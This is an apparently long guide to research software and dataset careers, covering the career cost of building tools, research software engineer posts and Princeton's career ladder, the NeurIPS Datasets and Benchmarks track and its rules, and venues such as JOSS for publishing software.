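A fair comparison would take every dataset paper and every method paper accepted at the same conference in the same year, including those with no citations, and match them by their teams' size and earlier record. It should report the median as well as the average, since a few very popular datasets could raise the average far above what a typical author can expect. It would also have to count the months each paper took. If a dataset takes twice as long to produce as a new method, its authors could have written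 two method papers instead.

### Deciding whether to build

Estimating how much building sets back a career requires knowing how the same person would have done without it. None of these studies comes close to showing that. Brown and colleagues recommend following researchers over time, which would show whether people who start building fall behind others who had similar records at the same age. Such a study would have to track people who, like Travis Oliphant, left academia, or it would miss some of the largest losses.

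For now, someone who writes code for their own papers has little reason to worry about the h-index figures. Most first authors write code, and those who do so for most of their papers have about the same h-index as those who never code. Releasing that code probably won't reduce citations and might bring a few more, although answering users' questions can take time.

A tool for other people is a bigger commitment, and its main drawback for the builder is the papers they don't write. Builders can estimate this loss better from their own plans than from the 62% figure. A postdoc who normally publishes two papers a year would write about 1.5 fewer if they spent half their time on a library for eighteen months. Maintaining it one day a week for the next four years would mean losing about 1.6 more, slightly more than building it did. If the library produces one software paper, the postdoc is still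 about two papers behind. This estimate assumes that output falls in proportion to the time spent on the library and that the library doesn't speed up the postdoc's own research. If it does, the loss could be smaller or disappear.

A builder's return also depends on being an author of the paper that users cite, as the academics who improved BLAST knew. In *Cycling on the Freeway*, Westner, McCloy and colleagues (2025) warn of the same problem for people who join neuroscience software projects late. EEGLAB, one of the packages they discuss, has been cited more than 10,000 times in 20 years, but the six people who contributed to its code in the year to June 2024 benefit from those citations only if they are authors of the cited paper.

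Someone who would rather improve an existing tool than start a new one should first ask its maintainers how they credit new contributors and whether users can cite the version that includes the new work.

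## Choosing a post from which to build

For most builders, the main drawback of working on a tool is that they write fewer papers. How much that matters depends on their job. An assistant professor needs papers for tenure, but a research software engineer (RSE) may be able to be promoted without any.

Jobs also differ in pay, in security and in who decides what to build. The table describes typical cases, and individual employers vary.

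| Post | Pay | Security | Who chooses the work | What counts for promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhD student or postdoc | Usually the lowest | Ends after a few years | The supervisor, with some freedom | Papers, which help to win the next job |
| Tenure-track professor | Higher than most university staff posts | Uncertain until tenure, then very secure | The professor, if grants cover it | Mainly papers, grants and outside letters |
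| RSE in a central group | Below industry | Often a permanent contract | Mostly the researchers who need the software | Technical skill, independence, mentoring |
| RSE or staff scientist in one lab | Below the tenure track | Often lasts only as long as the lab's grants | The head of the lab | Often there is no higher post |
| Company engineer | Usually the highest | No tenure, and projects can end suddenly | The company | Value to the company's own teams |
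| Engineer at a non-profit | Varies widely | Depends on grants and donations | The organisation and its funders | Value to the organisation's projects |

Professors have the most freedom, but less time to write code. *Expanding Pathways for Career Research Scientists in Academia* (Thompson and Chapin, 2022) notes that faculty jobs increasingly consist of management, such as applying for grants. A professor with an idea for a library may end up raising money for students to write it. RSEs and staff scientists do more of the hands-on work, but usually on someone else's project.

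Few people who write research software do it full time. In a survey at the Swiss Paul Scherrer Institute (2025), about 13% of respondents spent all their working time on software development, and most spent a quarter or less.

A PhD or postdoc is a reasonable time to build a tool that also speeds up its author's research, since the author can keep publishing papers. Someone whose tool contains a new research idea, and who wants to decide how it develops, has good reason to try for a faculty job. People who mainly enjoy making software work well for others will probably do better in a large research software engineering group, or at a company that depends on the tool and lets them publish the code.

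### How the RSE role began

In March 2012, a small group at a workshop in Oxford asked why universities had no career for software developers. The Software Sustainability Institute, a UK organisation that works to improve research software, ran the workshop. Hettrick (2016) recalls in *A not-so-brief history of Research Software Engineers* that the group thought developers first needed a name, and chose "research software engineer". In 2014, the institute searched 10,000 academic job adverts and found 400 for software development, which used almost 200 different job titles.

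The first workshop for research software engineers, in 2013, attracted 56 people and led to a UK association, which had 633 members by August 2016. Few labs can keep a software engineer busy full time, but nearly all need one occasionally, so University College London pioneered a central group whose engineers work for different labs as needed. With enough demand, such a group can offer long-term jobs. Once it has grown, it also needs senior engineers, which gives junior engineers senior posts to aim for.

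The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a UK government funder, helped more groups start. In 2015 it offered five-year fellowships that paid for a research software engineer (RSE) and one other member of staff. Hettrick reports that 211 people applied for three places, and the council funded seven instead.

The role then spread abroad. The Software Sustainability Institute's *Research Software Engineers* reports about 40 groups in the UK, nine national or regional associations and around 10,000 RSEs worldwide. The US association passed 4,000 members in April 2026, according to the *US-RSE May 2026 Newsletter* (Tapera, 2026). People can join an association without holding an RSE post, so membership is a better guide to interest in the role than to the number of jobs.

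### What the surveys show

The Software Sustainability Institute began surveying research software engineers (RSEs) in 2016. Its latest international survey drew over 950 responses from 55 countries (Donnay, 2026, *RSE Survey Data Release*). The institute released the data in June 2026 and planned to publish detailed analyses over the following year. The figures below come from the previous survey, in 2022, as reported in the institute's *Current employment*.

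| Where respondents worked | Number who answered | Permanent, institution pays | Permanent, project funds pay | All permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 154 | 40% | 38% | 78% |
| United Kingdom | 163 | 39% | 28% | 67% |
| Netherlands | 65 | 51% | 9% | 60% |
| Germany | 239 | 27% | 3% | 30% |
| All countries | 939 | 38% | 17% | 55% |

The share of RSEs with permanent contracts is 48 percentage points higher in the United States than in Germany. But if a project pays the salary, even a permanent job may disappear when the project's money runs out. If we count only the permanent jobs that institutions pay for themselves, the difference falls to 13 points.

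The median salary was between $90,000 and $110,000 in the United States, between €55,000 and €66,000 in Germany, and between about £32,000 and £43,000 in the UK. These ranges combine junior and senior people, and pay has probably risen since 2022.

The respondents were volunteers, and far more came from some employers than from others. Of the 99 American respondents who named their university, 15 worked at Princeton, whose central RSE group had only 14 engineers at the end of that year. Engineers who work alone on short contracts are less likely to hear about a survey like this, so the figures probably make RSE jobs look more secure than they are.

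*5 Challenges Currently Facing the RSE Career Path* (Cosden, 2019) cites an earlier survey in which RSEs rated their job satisfaction at 8 out of 10 on average. That is encouraging, but the survey would have missed those who had left because they were unhappy.

### Princeton's career ladder

Princeton created its first RSE post in 2016 and added a senior one in 2020, but by 2022 two levels were no longer enough. Cosden, Holtz and Bretheim (2026), in *Designing and Implementing a Comprehensive Research Software Engineer Career Ladder*, report that Princeton's RSE group was losing engineers to companies and could offer its best staff little chance of promotion. Job descriptions and pay scales were inconsistent, and the group needed a way to fill at least ten more posts for which it had money.

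The group worked with Princeton's personnel staff and an outside consultant, who compared its jobs with similar ones elsewhere and placed them on a standard six-level scale for professional staff. Every RSE post ranked at the third level or above. The new ladder, introduced in November 2022, has six steps.

| Level | Princeton's description | Years of experience | Mentoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associate RSE | Trainee | 0–3 | Receives it |
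| RSE I | Practicing | 2–5 | Needs it regularly |
| RSE II | Proficient | 4–8 | Needs it occasionally |
| Senior RSE | Independent | 7 or more | Mentors others |
| Lead RSE | Leader/expert | 10 or more | Mentors others and may lead a team |
| Principal RSE | Leader/expert | 15 or more | Mentors others and may build a mentoring programme |

Every level requires a bachelor's degree, and graduate study counts towards experience. A new PhD who spent five years on relevant research might therefore start as an RSE I or RSE II. Lead and principal engineers can manage up to three people but don't have to, so an engineer can reach the top level without becoming a manager. The directors who run the group have a separate track.

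Cosden and colleagues divide each job into seven kinds of work: applying knowledge of the research field, software engineering, professional development, technical leadership, management, collaboration with departments and long-term strategy. Senior engineers spend less time learning and more time guiding others than junior engineers do. The group also distinguishes levels of seniority by how independently people work, how difficult their tasks are and how well they communicate.

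Publishing is not one of the seven, although papers can count among an engineer's outputs, along with software packages, new features and bug fixes. At Princeton, fixing bugs in an old library can help an engineer win promotion, even though it adds nothing to a professor's h-index. Such work is still hard to judge because the type and amount of output differ so much between projects.

Princeton's research software engineers (RSEs) belong to a central group but take their assignments from researchers in a lab or department. According to *Neuroscience needs a career path for software engineers*, an opinion article in The Transmitter by RSEs in a large neuroscience collaboration, either a department pays the salary or the lab that needs the engineer pays some or all of it. The article describes the posts as permanent in both cases.

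The choice of project can still limit promotion. Cosden and colleagues acknowledge that some posts depend on grants too small to pay for a more senior engineer. Someone who wants to lead a team may also have to change projects, because many projects need only one engineer. Before accepting such a post, a candidate should ask what happens when an engineer is ready for promotion and the project can't afford it.

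The group grew from 14 engineers in late 2022 to 36 by 2026, working in 23 academic units. Princeton had committed the money for much of that growth before it introduced the ladder, but the ladder made hiring easier. Managers now start from a standard job description and usually change less than 20% of it. Approvals that could take months now take weeks.

The evidence on retention is harder to interpret. Six people left for outside employers in the five years before the change, when the group averaged 8.7 members. Two left in the three years after it, when the group averaged 28.8. Cosden and colleagues report this as a fall in turnover from 70% to about 7%, but those figures cover periods of different lengths. Annual turnover fell from about 14% to 2%, still a large improvement. At the old rate, about twelve people would have left in the later three years, so the difference is probably not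 just chance.

It is much less clear that the career ladder is why Princeton's engineers stayed. Princeton also brought pay into line with the market when it introduced the ladder, and sometimes had to add university money to cover the new salary ranges. A university that copied the job titles without the money might not keep its engineers. Large American technology companies also began cutting jobs around the same time, which made leaving less attractive. Because the group grew so quickly, many of its members had only recently arrived.

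Cosden and colleagues consider the ladder a substantial factor, but not the only one. They run the group and so have an interest in its success, but their staff polls partly support them. In 2021 engineers named the lack of a clear career path as one of the main things to improve. In 2025 they were positive about the career structure but still wanted more clarity about promotion. Cosden and colleagues warn that Princeton is small and centralised, so the same approach may not work at a larger university where each school makes its own rules.

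### How these posts fail

The most obvious problem is that the funding ends. UCL advertised for a research software engineer to improve the long-term sustainability of Palaeoverse, a set of software tools for studying fossils. According to a copy of the advert, the job would last 24 months from March 2026, with an extension only if more funding became available. An engineer in such a post may have to start looking for another job well before the work is finished, and updates may stop soon after the contract ends.

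Short contracts also cost researchers money. In a survey of 256 UK researchers on fixed-term contracts, CDICE found average out-of-pocket costs of £2,213 for relocation and £2,995 for gaps between jobs.

Large groups offer engineers some protection when a grant ends. An engineer funded only by that grant loses their whole salary, but a group of ten engineers, each funded by a different grant, loses only a tenth of its income and can move the affected engineer to another project. This works less well if many grants are cut at once. In October 2026 Ithaka S+R, a research organisation that studies higher education, described the terms of US federal grants as still volatile.

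Personnel rules can also hold down pay. The Transmitter article reports that universities often appoint experienced RSEs as postdocs or staff collaborators because no suitable category exists. Personnel offices that set pay by academic degree find it hard to accept that a skilled engineer without a doctorate should earn more than a new master's graduate. A job title that doesn't match the work is a warning sign. In November 2026, Syracuse University advertised for a "Postdoctoral Researcher - Research Software Engineer". Such a post may suit a recent PhD, but *A farewell to RSEs* (Hettrick, 2021) warns that people with the wrong title are judged by irrelevant criteria. Candidates should ask what the next grade is and whether anyone has reached it.

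Often there is no higher grade to move into, especially for the only engineer in a lab. Cosden points out that a lab with work for one RSE has no senior post to offer, however good that person becomes. The engineer may get a raise and "senior" in the title, but the job stays the same. The head of the lab is the formal supervisor, and the Transmitter article explains that an engineer in this position can't hire or manage junior RSEs. In a collaboration between universities, the head of the lab and the collaboration's lead engineer may also give the engineer conflicting instructions.

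Engineers also risk being left off papers, as happened to some of the programmers in Brown and colleagues' study. A missing authorship may matter little for promotion as an RSE at Princeton, but it matters more to someone who later applies for a faculty job or a research grant, where a committee will look for papers. Engineers may not discover the omission until the first paper appears, so they should agree on authorship rules when they join a project.

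Finally, companies can hire the engineers away. Cosden expects that universities will never match industry salaries, and warns that when a lone engineer leaves, the project may die. Users can check for this risk by finding out whether a second person knows the code well enough to release a new version. Leaving may be good for the engineers. About a quarter of RSEs, though, came to their current role from industry (Donnay, 2026, *2026 International RSE Survey*).

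Generative AI makes the future of these jobs harder to predict. *Research Software Engineers in the Age of GenAI* (Druskat, Barker and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is changing the role but that RSEs remain just as important. Cosden is a coauthor, and people who lead RSE groups have an interest in that conclusion. A professor who can get a first version of a program from an AI system has less reason to hire someone to write it. Jobs maintaining a widely used library are probably safer, since someone still has to decide which changes to accept and answer for the results.

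### Career research scientists

Thompson and Chapin want American universities to create more long-term posts for "career research scientists", experienced lab members who keep doing research instead of running the lab. RSEs are one example. Students and postdocs usually leave after a few years, and a project can collapse when the student who wrote its code graduates. A permanent scientist could keep the code working and teach each new group of students how to use it.

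The proposal describes a disincentive to hiring such people, which Thompson and Chapin call the "research scientist tax". One scientist costs about as much as two or three graduate students. The National Science Foundation (NSF) also judges grant applications partly on their wider benefits to society, including the training of students. A professor who asks for a scientist instead of students therefore risks a lower score.

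Thompson and Chapin suggest that the NSF hold a workshop on the problem and that the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, set up a similar working group. They also propose two pilot programmes. In one, the NSF would pay for RSEs in the labs of professors who don't yet have tenure, with a target of at least one RSE for every three graduate students. In the other, an early-career professor and a career research scientist would jointly run a lab with five to seven years of funding.

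The first pilot would be expensive. If an RSE costs as much as two or three students, adding one for every three students would raise a lab's bill for students and engineers by between two-thirds and 100%. Without new money, the programme would have to support fewer students or fewer labs. That might be worthwhile if one engineer made several students much more productive, but the proposal offers little direct evidence for this. Its main example is deep learning, which advanced quickly after companies paid for easy-to-use software in the mid-2010s. Faster chips and larger datasets also contributed, so it is unclear from this example how much the engineers added.

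The joint labs would address a different problem, because the scientist would share control of the research. Thompson and Chapin mention two labs that already work this way, one at MIT and one at the Broad Institute. Two successful partnerships don't show that the arrangement would work for people who team up because a funder encouraged them to.

### The objection to a separate track

Critics can object that all these posts make builders second-class instead of changing how universities judge faculty. A department with an RSE group could tell anyone who wants credit for software to join it, while its tenure committee kept its criteria unchanged, which would not help an assistant professor who maintains a popular library.

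Some evidence supports this worry. Thompson and Chapin themselves describe staff posts as lower in status and pay than the tenure track. Hettrick met academics who saw software developers only as technicians, and wrote in 2021 that not all universities yet accepted RSEs as first-class members of the research community. RSEs also usually have less say over what they build, even in a good group like Princeton's.

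Supporters of the RSE role disagree about how much academic credit matters. Hettrick wants universities to recognise software as a research output in its own right and to judge RSEs by it. Cosden ranks credit below problems such as short contracts and pay, because RSEs at a supportive university don't have to meet the same criteria as researchers. Cosden's position makes sense for someone who intends to remain an RSE, but Hettrick's concern is more pressing for someone who may want a faculty job later.

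Even if the committees that judge faculty gave full credit for tools, most people who want to build research software at a university would still need another kind of job. Computing departments award roughly seven doctorates for every assistant professorship they fill. Full credit would help more builders win those posts, but the number of posts would stay the same.

The tracks don't have to be completely separate. *The growth of Research Software Engineering* (2024), a talk at a Nordic RSE conference, outlines an RSE career path from junior engineer to "Director / Professor". The British fellowships gave RSEs funding of their own, and joint labs would let them share decisions about research.

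Few universities offer these routes, so an RSE who might later want a faculty job should try to keep publishing. Before accepting a post, they should ask whether the group would give them time for their own research and whether they can be lead author on a paper about software they build.

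## Publishing a dataset or benchmark

Anyone who may later want a faculty job needs papers, and until 2021 NeurIPS accepted few about new datasets. In *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track*, Vanschoren and Yeung (2021) reported that the conference had been accepting fewer than five papers a year on new datasets, plus about ten that systematically tested algorithms across many datasets.

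They attributed this partly to the review process, which suited papers about algorithms. Reviews were double-blind, so reviewers and authors didn't know each other's names, which is hard to arrange for a dataset on its makers' own website. Datasets also need extra checks, such as on how people collected the data and whether it will stay available. Researchers with a new algorithm also had good reason to stick to a few popular datasets, because a record score on one helped get a paper accepted.

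NeurIPS tried to change incentives by creating a separate track for datasets and benchmarks, with its own review criteria. Hiring and tenure committees already gave credit for papers at good conferences, so they could credit a dataset paper without changing how they evaluated candidates. Through the track, researchers can also get credit for a dataset before anyone has used it.

### How the track grew

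| Year | Submissions | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 484 | 174 | 36% |
| 2023 | 987 | – | – |
| 2024 | 1,820 | about 460 | 25.3% |
| 2025 | 1,995 | 497 | 24.9% |

*Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Papers* (Vanschoren and Yeung, 2021) gives the first year's figures. Submissions doubled in two years, then almost doubled again in the next. They grew by only 10% in 2025, which the track's chairs took as a sign that the track was settling down (NeurIPS, *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs*, 2025). *Croissant Baker* (2026), a paper about a tool for documenting datasets, gives the number of acceptances for 2025.

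The track used to be easier to get into. By 2024 its acceptance rate was almost the same as the main track's 25.8%, and the chairs described this as a first step towards common standards. The two rates stayed close in 2025, when the main track accepted 24.5% of its 21,575 submissions, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Similar rates don't prove the tracks are equally hard to get into, because different people submit to them.

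The track's papers appeared in separate proceedings in 2021 but have been in the main conference proceedings since then. One of the four best papers of 2025 came from the track, according to the NeurIPS (2025) fact sheet.

NeurIPS renamed its Datasets and Benchmarks track the Evaluations and Datasets track for 2026. ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, reports in its summary *NeurIPS 2026* that the conference accepted 9,112 items across all tracks that year, up 46% from 6,233. The renamed track may have grown faster or slower than that.

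The jump from about 15 papers a year to 174 happened as soon as the track opened, so most of it was probably due to the new venue. Some of those 174 would have appeared at other conferences anyway, so the number of datasets in the world rose by less. Another likely cause of the later growth is interest in large language models, which took off after 2022 and led researchers to need new ways to test them. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) reports that the share of papers presenting benchmarks, in a large sample of research papers, rose between 2020 and 2025 and rose faster after 2022. In the track itself, language processing accounted for about 15% of papers in 2021, while language and language models accounted for a third in 2025.

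### Choosing the track

Suppose a research group has taken 20,000 photographs of crop leaves, and plant pathologists have labelled the disease in each one. The group wants to publish the collection at NeurIPS under the 2026 rules.

The group must first choose a track, because authors can't switch later or submit the same paper to two tracks. NeurIPS (2026) advises choosing by the paper's main contribution. The paper belongs in the main track if that contribution is a new model that recognises diseases better and the photographs are only used to test it, or in Evaluations and Datasets if the photographs are the main contribution.

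The same advice gives examples. ImageNet, a very large 2009 collection of labelled images, would go to Evaluations and Datasets. A model that forecasts the weather ten days ahead would go to the main track, even though its authors also had to work out how to score forecasts of extreme events. *Fairness Through Awareness*, a mostly theoretical paper from 2011, would go to Evaluations and Datasets because its main contribution is a new definition of fairness that others can measure. In unclear cases, authors should decide how they want reviewers to judge the paper.

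### Stating what the data is for

The group must also explain how others can use its photographs to evaluate AI systems. For example, if it says that a model's score on the photographs shows how well the model will recognise diseases on farms that weren't in its training data, it must state its assumptions, such as that leaves on other farms look like the ones it photographed. It must also state the limits, such as which crops it didn't photograph.

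This requirement is the main change behind the new name. NeurIPS (2026) argues that researchers often disagree about results because they tested their systems differently, and that the choice of test can affect a conclusion as much as the model's design. The track therefore treats evaluation as a research subject in its own right. A large dataset is out of scope if it has no stated problem or way of assessing the models that use it, since reviewers would have no basis for judging it.

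Data for training models is still welcome, but researchers must show that it improves performance on a stated task, not just say that it has potential. NeurIPS tells its reviewers that "Datasets-as-endpoints don't meet the bar on their own."

The rule makes it harder for people who collect data to get credit at NeurIPS. They have to run experiments first, even when a collection is valuable because nobody yet knows what it will be good for. A group that is good at fieldwork may need to find a machine-learning partner and share authorship. Still, the requirement is reasonable for a machine-learning conference. The experiments may reveal faults in the data before other people rely on it, and data journals can publish the collections that don't fit.

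### Hosting and documenting the data

The photographs must be online by the full-paper deadline, which was 6 May in 2026. The NeurIPS call for papers lists four suitable hosts (Dataverse, Kaggle, Hugging Face and OpenML) and allows a custom site if the dataset needs one. Any dataset over 4 gigabytes also needs a small sample, so that reviewers can inspect it without downloading everything. The group's photographs would need one because, at 3 megabytes each, they would take up 60 gigabytes.

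The group must also submit a Croissant file. Croissant is a standard format for recording facts about a dataset, such as its name, licence and files, in a form that software can read. It also lets common machine-learning programs load the data directly. The four hosts generate the basic file automatically. *NeurIPS Datasets & Benchmarks* (Aroyo, Locatello and colleagues, 2025) explains that reviewers previously lacked a reliable, standard way to check datasets. NeurIPS encouraged authors to use Croissant in 2024, when many found it a burden, and made it compulsory in 2025 after the hosts added support for it.

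In 2025, all but two of the accepted papers that linked to a public dataset complied. *Croissant Baker* found a retrievable file for 426 of the 497 accepted papers. Of the 71 without one, 69 had no public link to a dataset, and many of these may have introduced no new data.

In 2025, few authors used the optional part of Croissant that covers how people collected the data, its biases and any sensitive content. A shorter version became compulsory in 2026. *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026) offered authors an online form for filling in the fields and a program for checking the result. The crop group would have to add these fields itself, since its host generates only the basic ones.

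A group that isn't ready to publish its data can give reviewers a private link through Kaggle or Dataverse, but must make the data public by the deadline for the paper's final version. It may keep some test photographs secret so that AI companies can't train on the answers, as long as the public part is the paper's main contribution. It may restrict access only where the public interest requires it, as with medical records, and the application process must be quick and open to a wide range of people.

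### Anonymity and code

Until 2025 the track used single-blind review, in which reviewers know who the authors are. Double-blind review became the default in 2026. The crop group can ask for an exception if it can't hide its identity, perhaps because the photographs show its university's research farm. The instructions to reviewers rule out this exception for benchmark papers, but under the call for papers, a best effort at anonymity is enough when a benchmark builds on code that others would recognise.

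NeurIPS (2025) required code with dataset and benchmark submissions. In 2026 code is compulsory only if the main contribution is something that people run, such as a set of tests, a data generator or a software tool. Other authors can leave it out if they explain why and describe their work in enough detail for reviewers to assess it. The call for papers lists benchmark suites among the products that need code, but the instructions to reviewers only "strongly encourage" it for benchmarks. Submitting a benchmark's code is the safer choice, because a reviewer who can't run the tests has an easy reason to reject the paper.

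A paper in this track can therefore be about software, but only if the software helps people evaluate AI systems. A program that scores disease-recognition models or tests the safety of chatbots would qualify, but a general library like NumPy would not.

### How reviewers judge data

Reviewers of a paper about an algorithm can look for a mistake in a proof or an unfair comparison, but the track's 2025 chairs observed that a dataset paper is less likely to be "technically incorrect". They thought this might explain why reviewers gave higher scores than in the main track, with less difference between papers. Two papers of very different merit could have the same average score.

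The chairs also found the value of a dataset highly subjective. A dataset for a rare crop disease might matter enormously to the few people who study it, while a dataset for testing chatbots might be one of dozens, and scores are a poor way to choose between them. The chairs therefore asked the senior colleagues overseeing each group of papers to rank those papers and explain in detail the merits of any that scored below the track's average. This is more careful than relying on scores alone, but the final choice still depends on a few people's opinions about what the field needs.

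Good reviewing also requires knowledge of two subjects. The crop group's paper needs someone who understands machine-learning data and someone who can tell leaf rust from leaf blight. After the 2025 decisions, NeurIPS surveyed 851 authors and 155 reviewers and concluded that the track had too few experts in the specialist subjects its papers now cover.

Of the authors who answered the survey, 58% agreed that the new requirements had made reviews fairer or more thorough, 15% saw little effect, and 25% said that review quality still had to improve. The critics complained of reviewers who took little part in discussions, feedback written by AI, and too much weight on new methods compared with practical value. The last complaint is worrying, since NeurIPS created the track because ordinary reviews undervalued data. In 2026, the conference banned reviewers in the track from any use of language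 models, even though it was experimenting with the models in the main track.

Of the 155 reviewers who responded, 11%, or only about 17 people, said they had judged datasets from the paper alone. Respondents made up about 6% of the track's 2,680 reviewers, and the true share may be higher because conscientious reviewers were probably more likely to answer. Someone preparing a dataset should assume that at least one reviewer will never open it, and should include typical examples and the results of quality checks in the paper.

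Careful data work doesn't guarantee acceptance. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) compared accepted and rejected NeurIPS dataset papers and found little difference in practices such as giving data labelers clear guidelines. The paper interprets this as a good sign, because it suggests that NeurIPS's rules for dataset papers improve even the rejected submissions. The finding also suggests that reviewers use other criteria to choose between papers that meet those rules.

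### Few datasets get most of the use

Publishing a dataset does not guarantee that anyone will use it. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021), one of the track's first papers, examined how machine-learning researchers used datasets between 2015 and 2020. Researchers working on the same task came to rely on fewer and fewer datasets. They also borrowed many datasets created for other tasks. Across the field, the popular datasets came mainly from a few elite institutions.

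Newer studies find similar patterns in narrower areas. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) reviews 517 papers on systems that suggest films or products. These papers used 270 datasets, but a small number dominated and the rest appeared only a few times.

*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) examined 73 papers on SMOTE, a method for training a system to recognise a rare category by creating artificial examples of it. Of the 775 datasets in those papers, 552 (71%) appeared in only one paper. Many of the others were variants of the same few sources. When the study grouped these variants into families, 41 of the 491 families accounted for half of all use. More than half of the papers used some version of a single dataset about the bacterium *E. coli*. Two datasets made from another source, on yeast, contain the same 51 examples of the rare category, so testing a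 method on both provides much less evidence than it appears to.

These newer studies each describe one research area, and they don't show whether use has become more concentrated since the track opened. Koch and colleagues measured a trend, but their data ends the year before that. So nobody has yet tested whether the track has helped new datasets compete with old ones.

Some concentration is useful, since researchers can compare two systems fairly only by testing both on the same data. Popular datasets can also lose their position. ImageNet was long the most widely used image dataset, but *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling* found that its use peaked in 2022. But the track mostly changed the supply of datasets. A researcher with a new algorithm still has an incentive to test it on data that reviewers know, even if a better dataset is available.

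Someone deciding whether to build a dataset can reasonably assume that few other groups will use it, so the NeurIPS paper may be most of the credit they ever get. This makes the track more valuable to the typical author, but it can also reward datasets that turn out to be of little use to others.

### Upkeep after publication

From the start, the track made authors responsible for keeping their data accessible and dealing with problems such as rights violations. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) analysed 232 of the track's dataset papers from 2021 to 2023 and found a maintenance policy in 54% of them, compared with 0.4% of papers in data journals. The comparison favours NeurIPS because the track encouraged authors to attach documents based on the guidelines the study used as its checklist. But the gap is too large to dismiss, and it shows that a venue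 can get authors to plan for maintenance by asking about it.

The study didn't check whether authors carried out their plans. The track's strongest penalties apply before publication. NeurIPS can remove a paper if its authors fail to release the data on time, or change it so much during review that the reviews no longer apply. Someone who spends years after publication correcting labels and answering questions gets no further credit from the conference.

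The 2025 hosting rules solve part of this problem. A dataset on Hugging Face is less likely to vanish than one on a student's web page, and more than 80% of accepted papers that year used one of the four recommended hosts. But a host only keeps the files available and doesn't detect errors such as wrong labels on a tenth of the crop photographs.

Sometimes upkeep means getting people to stop using a dataset. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) describes one that went offline in June 2019 after the Financial Times and two researchers drew attention to it. Copies and modified versions were still available the following year, and researchers were using them in papers. Rules about permanent hosting can't prevent this, so someone would have to contact the users or ask reviewers to watch for the withdrawn data.

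NeurIPS could reward upkeep by judging datasets again after several years. Its Test of Time award already does something similar for papers, and in 2025 it went to a 2015 paper on a method for detecting objects in images. A similar award for datasets that are still correct and in use would at least recognise a few maintainers. A prize at release would do less. *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026), a review of 204 papers on educational data, found that two prize-winning datasets in the field were each used six times, but another winner only once.

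### New benchmarks or repaired ones

The track has mostly published new data. About 80% of its papers introduced a dataset, either alone or with a benchmark, in 2021, and 84% did in 2025. The categories may not have been exactly the same in both years, but there is no sign of a shift towards repairing existing datasets.

Researchers have good reasons to publish a new benchmark rather than fix an existing one. A new benchmark has its own name and paper for others to cite. When someone fixes another group's benchmark, the citations tend to go to the original paper, as the academics who improved BLAST feared would happen with their work. Users may also resist the correction, because scores on the repaired version can't be compared directly with those in older papers.

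The 2026 rules try to make fixing existing benchmarks more attractive. They explicitly welcome papers that check earlier evaluations, improve existing ones or study saturation, when the best systems score so highly on a benchmark that it can no longer separate them. Reviewers should accept that exposing a fault can be original work, and authors don't need to show that a new system beats an old one. For example, a researcher who found that 6% of the answers in a popular test were wrong, and that correcting them changed which model came first, could now have a strong submission. A further 50 corrections to the same test probably wouldn't make another strong submission, even if they were useful.

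It is still unclear whether many people will take up the offer. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which publishes attempts to repeat earlier results, also became an official NeurIPS track in 2026. It accepted 16 papers (ML Reproducibility Challenge, *MLRC 2026*, 2026). That is very few for a conference of that size, which suggests that a venue alone won't create much interest in checking old work.

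### How committees see these papers

Papers from the track appear in the same proceedings as other NeurIPS papers, pass a similarly selective review, and count toward an author's h-index in the same way. A committee that judges papers roughly by the conference's name therefore has little reason to discount them. The University of Mannheim's *Two Papers accepted for NeuRIPS 2025 Datasets and Benchmarks Track* shows how a department can present such work. It cites the conference's A* grade, the highest in a widely used ranking of computing conferences, and an acceptance rate of 25%.

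No study has yet compared how tenure committees treat papers from the main track and the datasets track. Some committee members may see "Datasets and Benchmarks" on a curriculum vitae and assume that the paper contains no real research. Critics of separate posts for research software engineers have a similar worry. A fair test would give committees otherwise identical records, with either two main-track papers or two datasets-track papers, and compare their ratings.

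NeurIPS has made its Datasets and Benchmarks track as selective as its main track, which makes the track's papers easier to defend to a sceptical committee. About three-quarters of submissions are rejected, though, and some of those may have taken a year of data collection. Researchers can improve a rejected paper and submit it elsewhere, but anyone planning a career around datasets should allow for at least one rejection. It would also be risky to have no other work under way between submission in May and the decision in late September.

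### Other places to publish data

Other machine-learning conferences accept dataset papers, usually alongside papers on methods. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* found that CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, had the lowest share of dataset papers describing guidelines and quality checks, and urged it to adopt rules like those at NeurIPS. Having fewer rules saves authors paperwork but makes it less certain that reviewers will notice careful work.

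Journals for data papers, such as *Scientific Data*, suit collections that are useful beyond machine learning. Vanschoren and Yeung noted that these journals tend to focus on the data itself and less on its relation to machine learning. They are therefore also well suited to data that has no use in evaluation yet. The *Journal of Data-centric Machine Learning Research* is closer in subject to the NeurIPS track.

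The crop group's choice should depend on who will judge its members next. A computer scientist applying for assistant professorships would probably gain more from publishing at NeurIPS, while a plant scientist would probably gain more from publishing in a journal.

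## Publishing software and getting software and data cited

Suppose the crop group has also written a library that plant scientists could use to find and measure diseased patches in any collection of leaf photographs. To get career credit for it, the group needs to choose where to publish a software paper, archive each release under a permanent identifier, add a citation file, tell users what to cite and track who uses the library.

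### Choosing a venue

The *Journal of Open Source Software* (JOSS) publishes short papers about research software from any field. The papers can't focus on new results obtained with the software. JOSS charges no fees and assigns at least two reviewers, who install the software, check that it works and read its documentation. They discuss improvements with the authors publicly on GitHub.

JOSS's *Review criteria* allow a package to solve a problem that other packages already solve. Its authors must cite those packages, explain what theirs adds and say why they didn't contribute to an existing one instead. The priority rule therefore matters less at JOSS than at most venues.

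The software needs at least six months of public development, with releases and a record of bug reports or proposed changes. A package by a single developer can qualify if other groups have used it in their research. The crop group should therefore make its code public at the start, because a postdoc on a two-year contract who kept it private for eighteen months could not submit until the contract ended.

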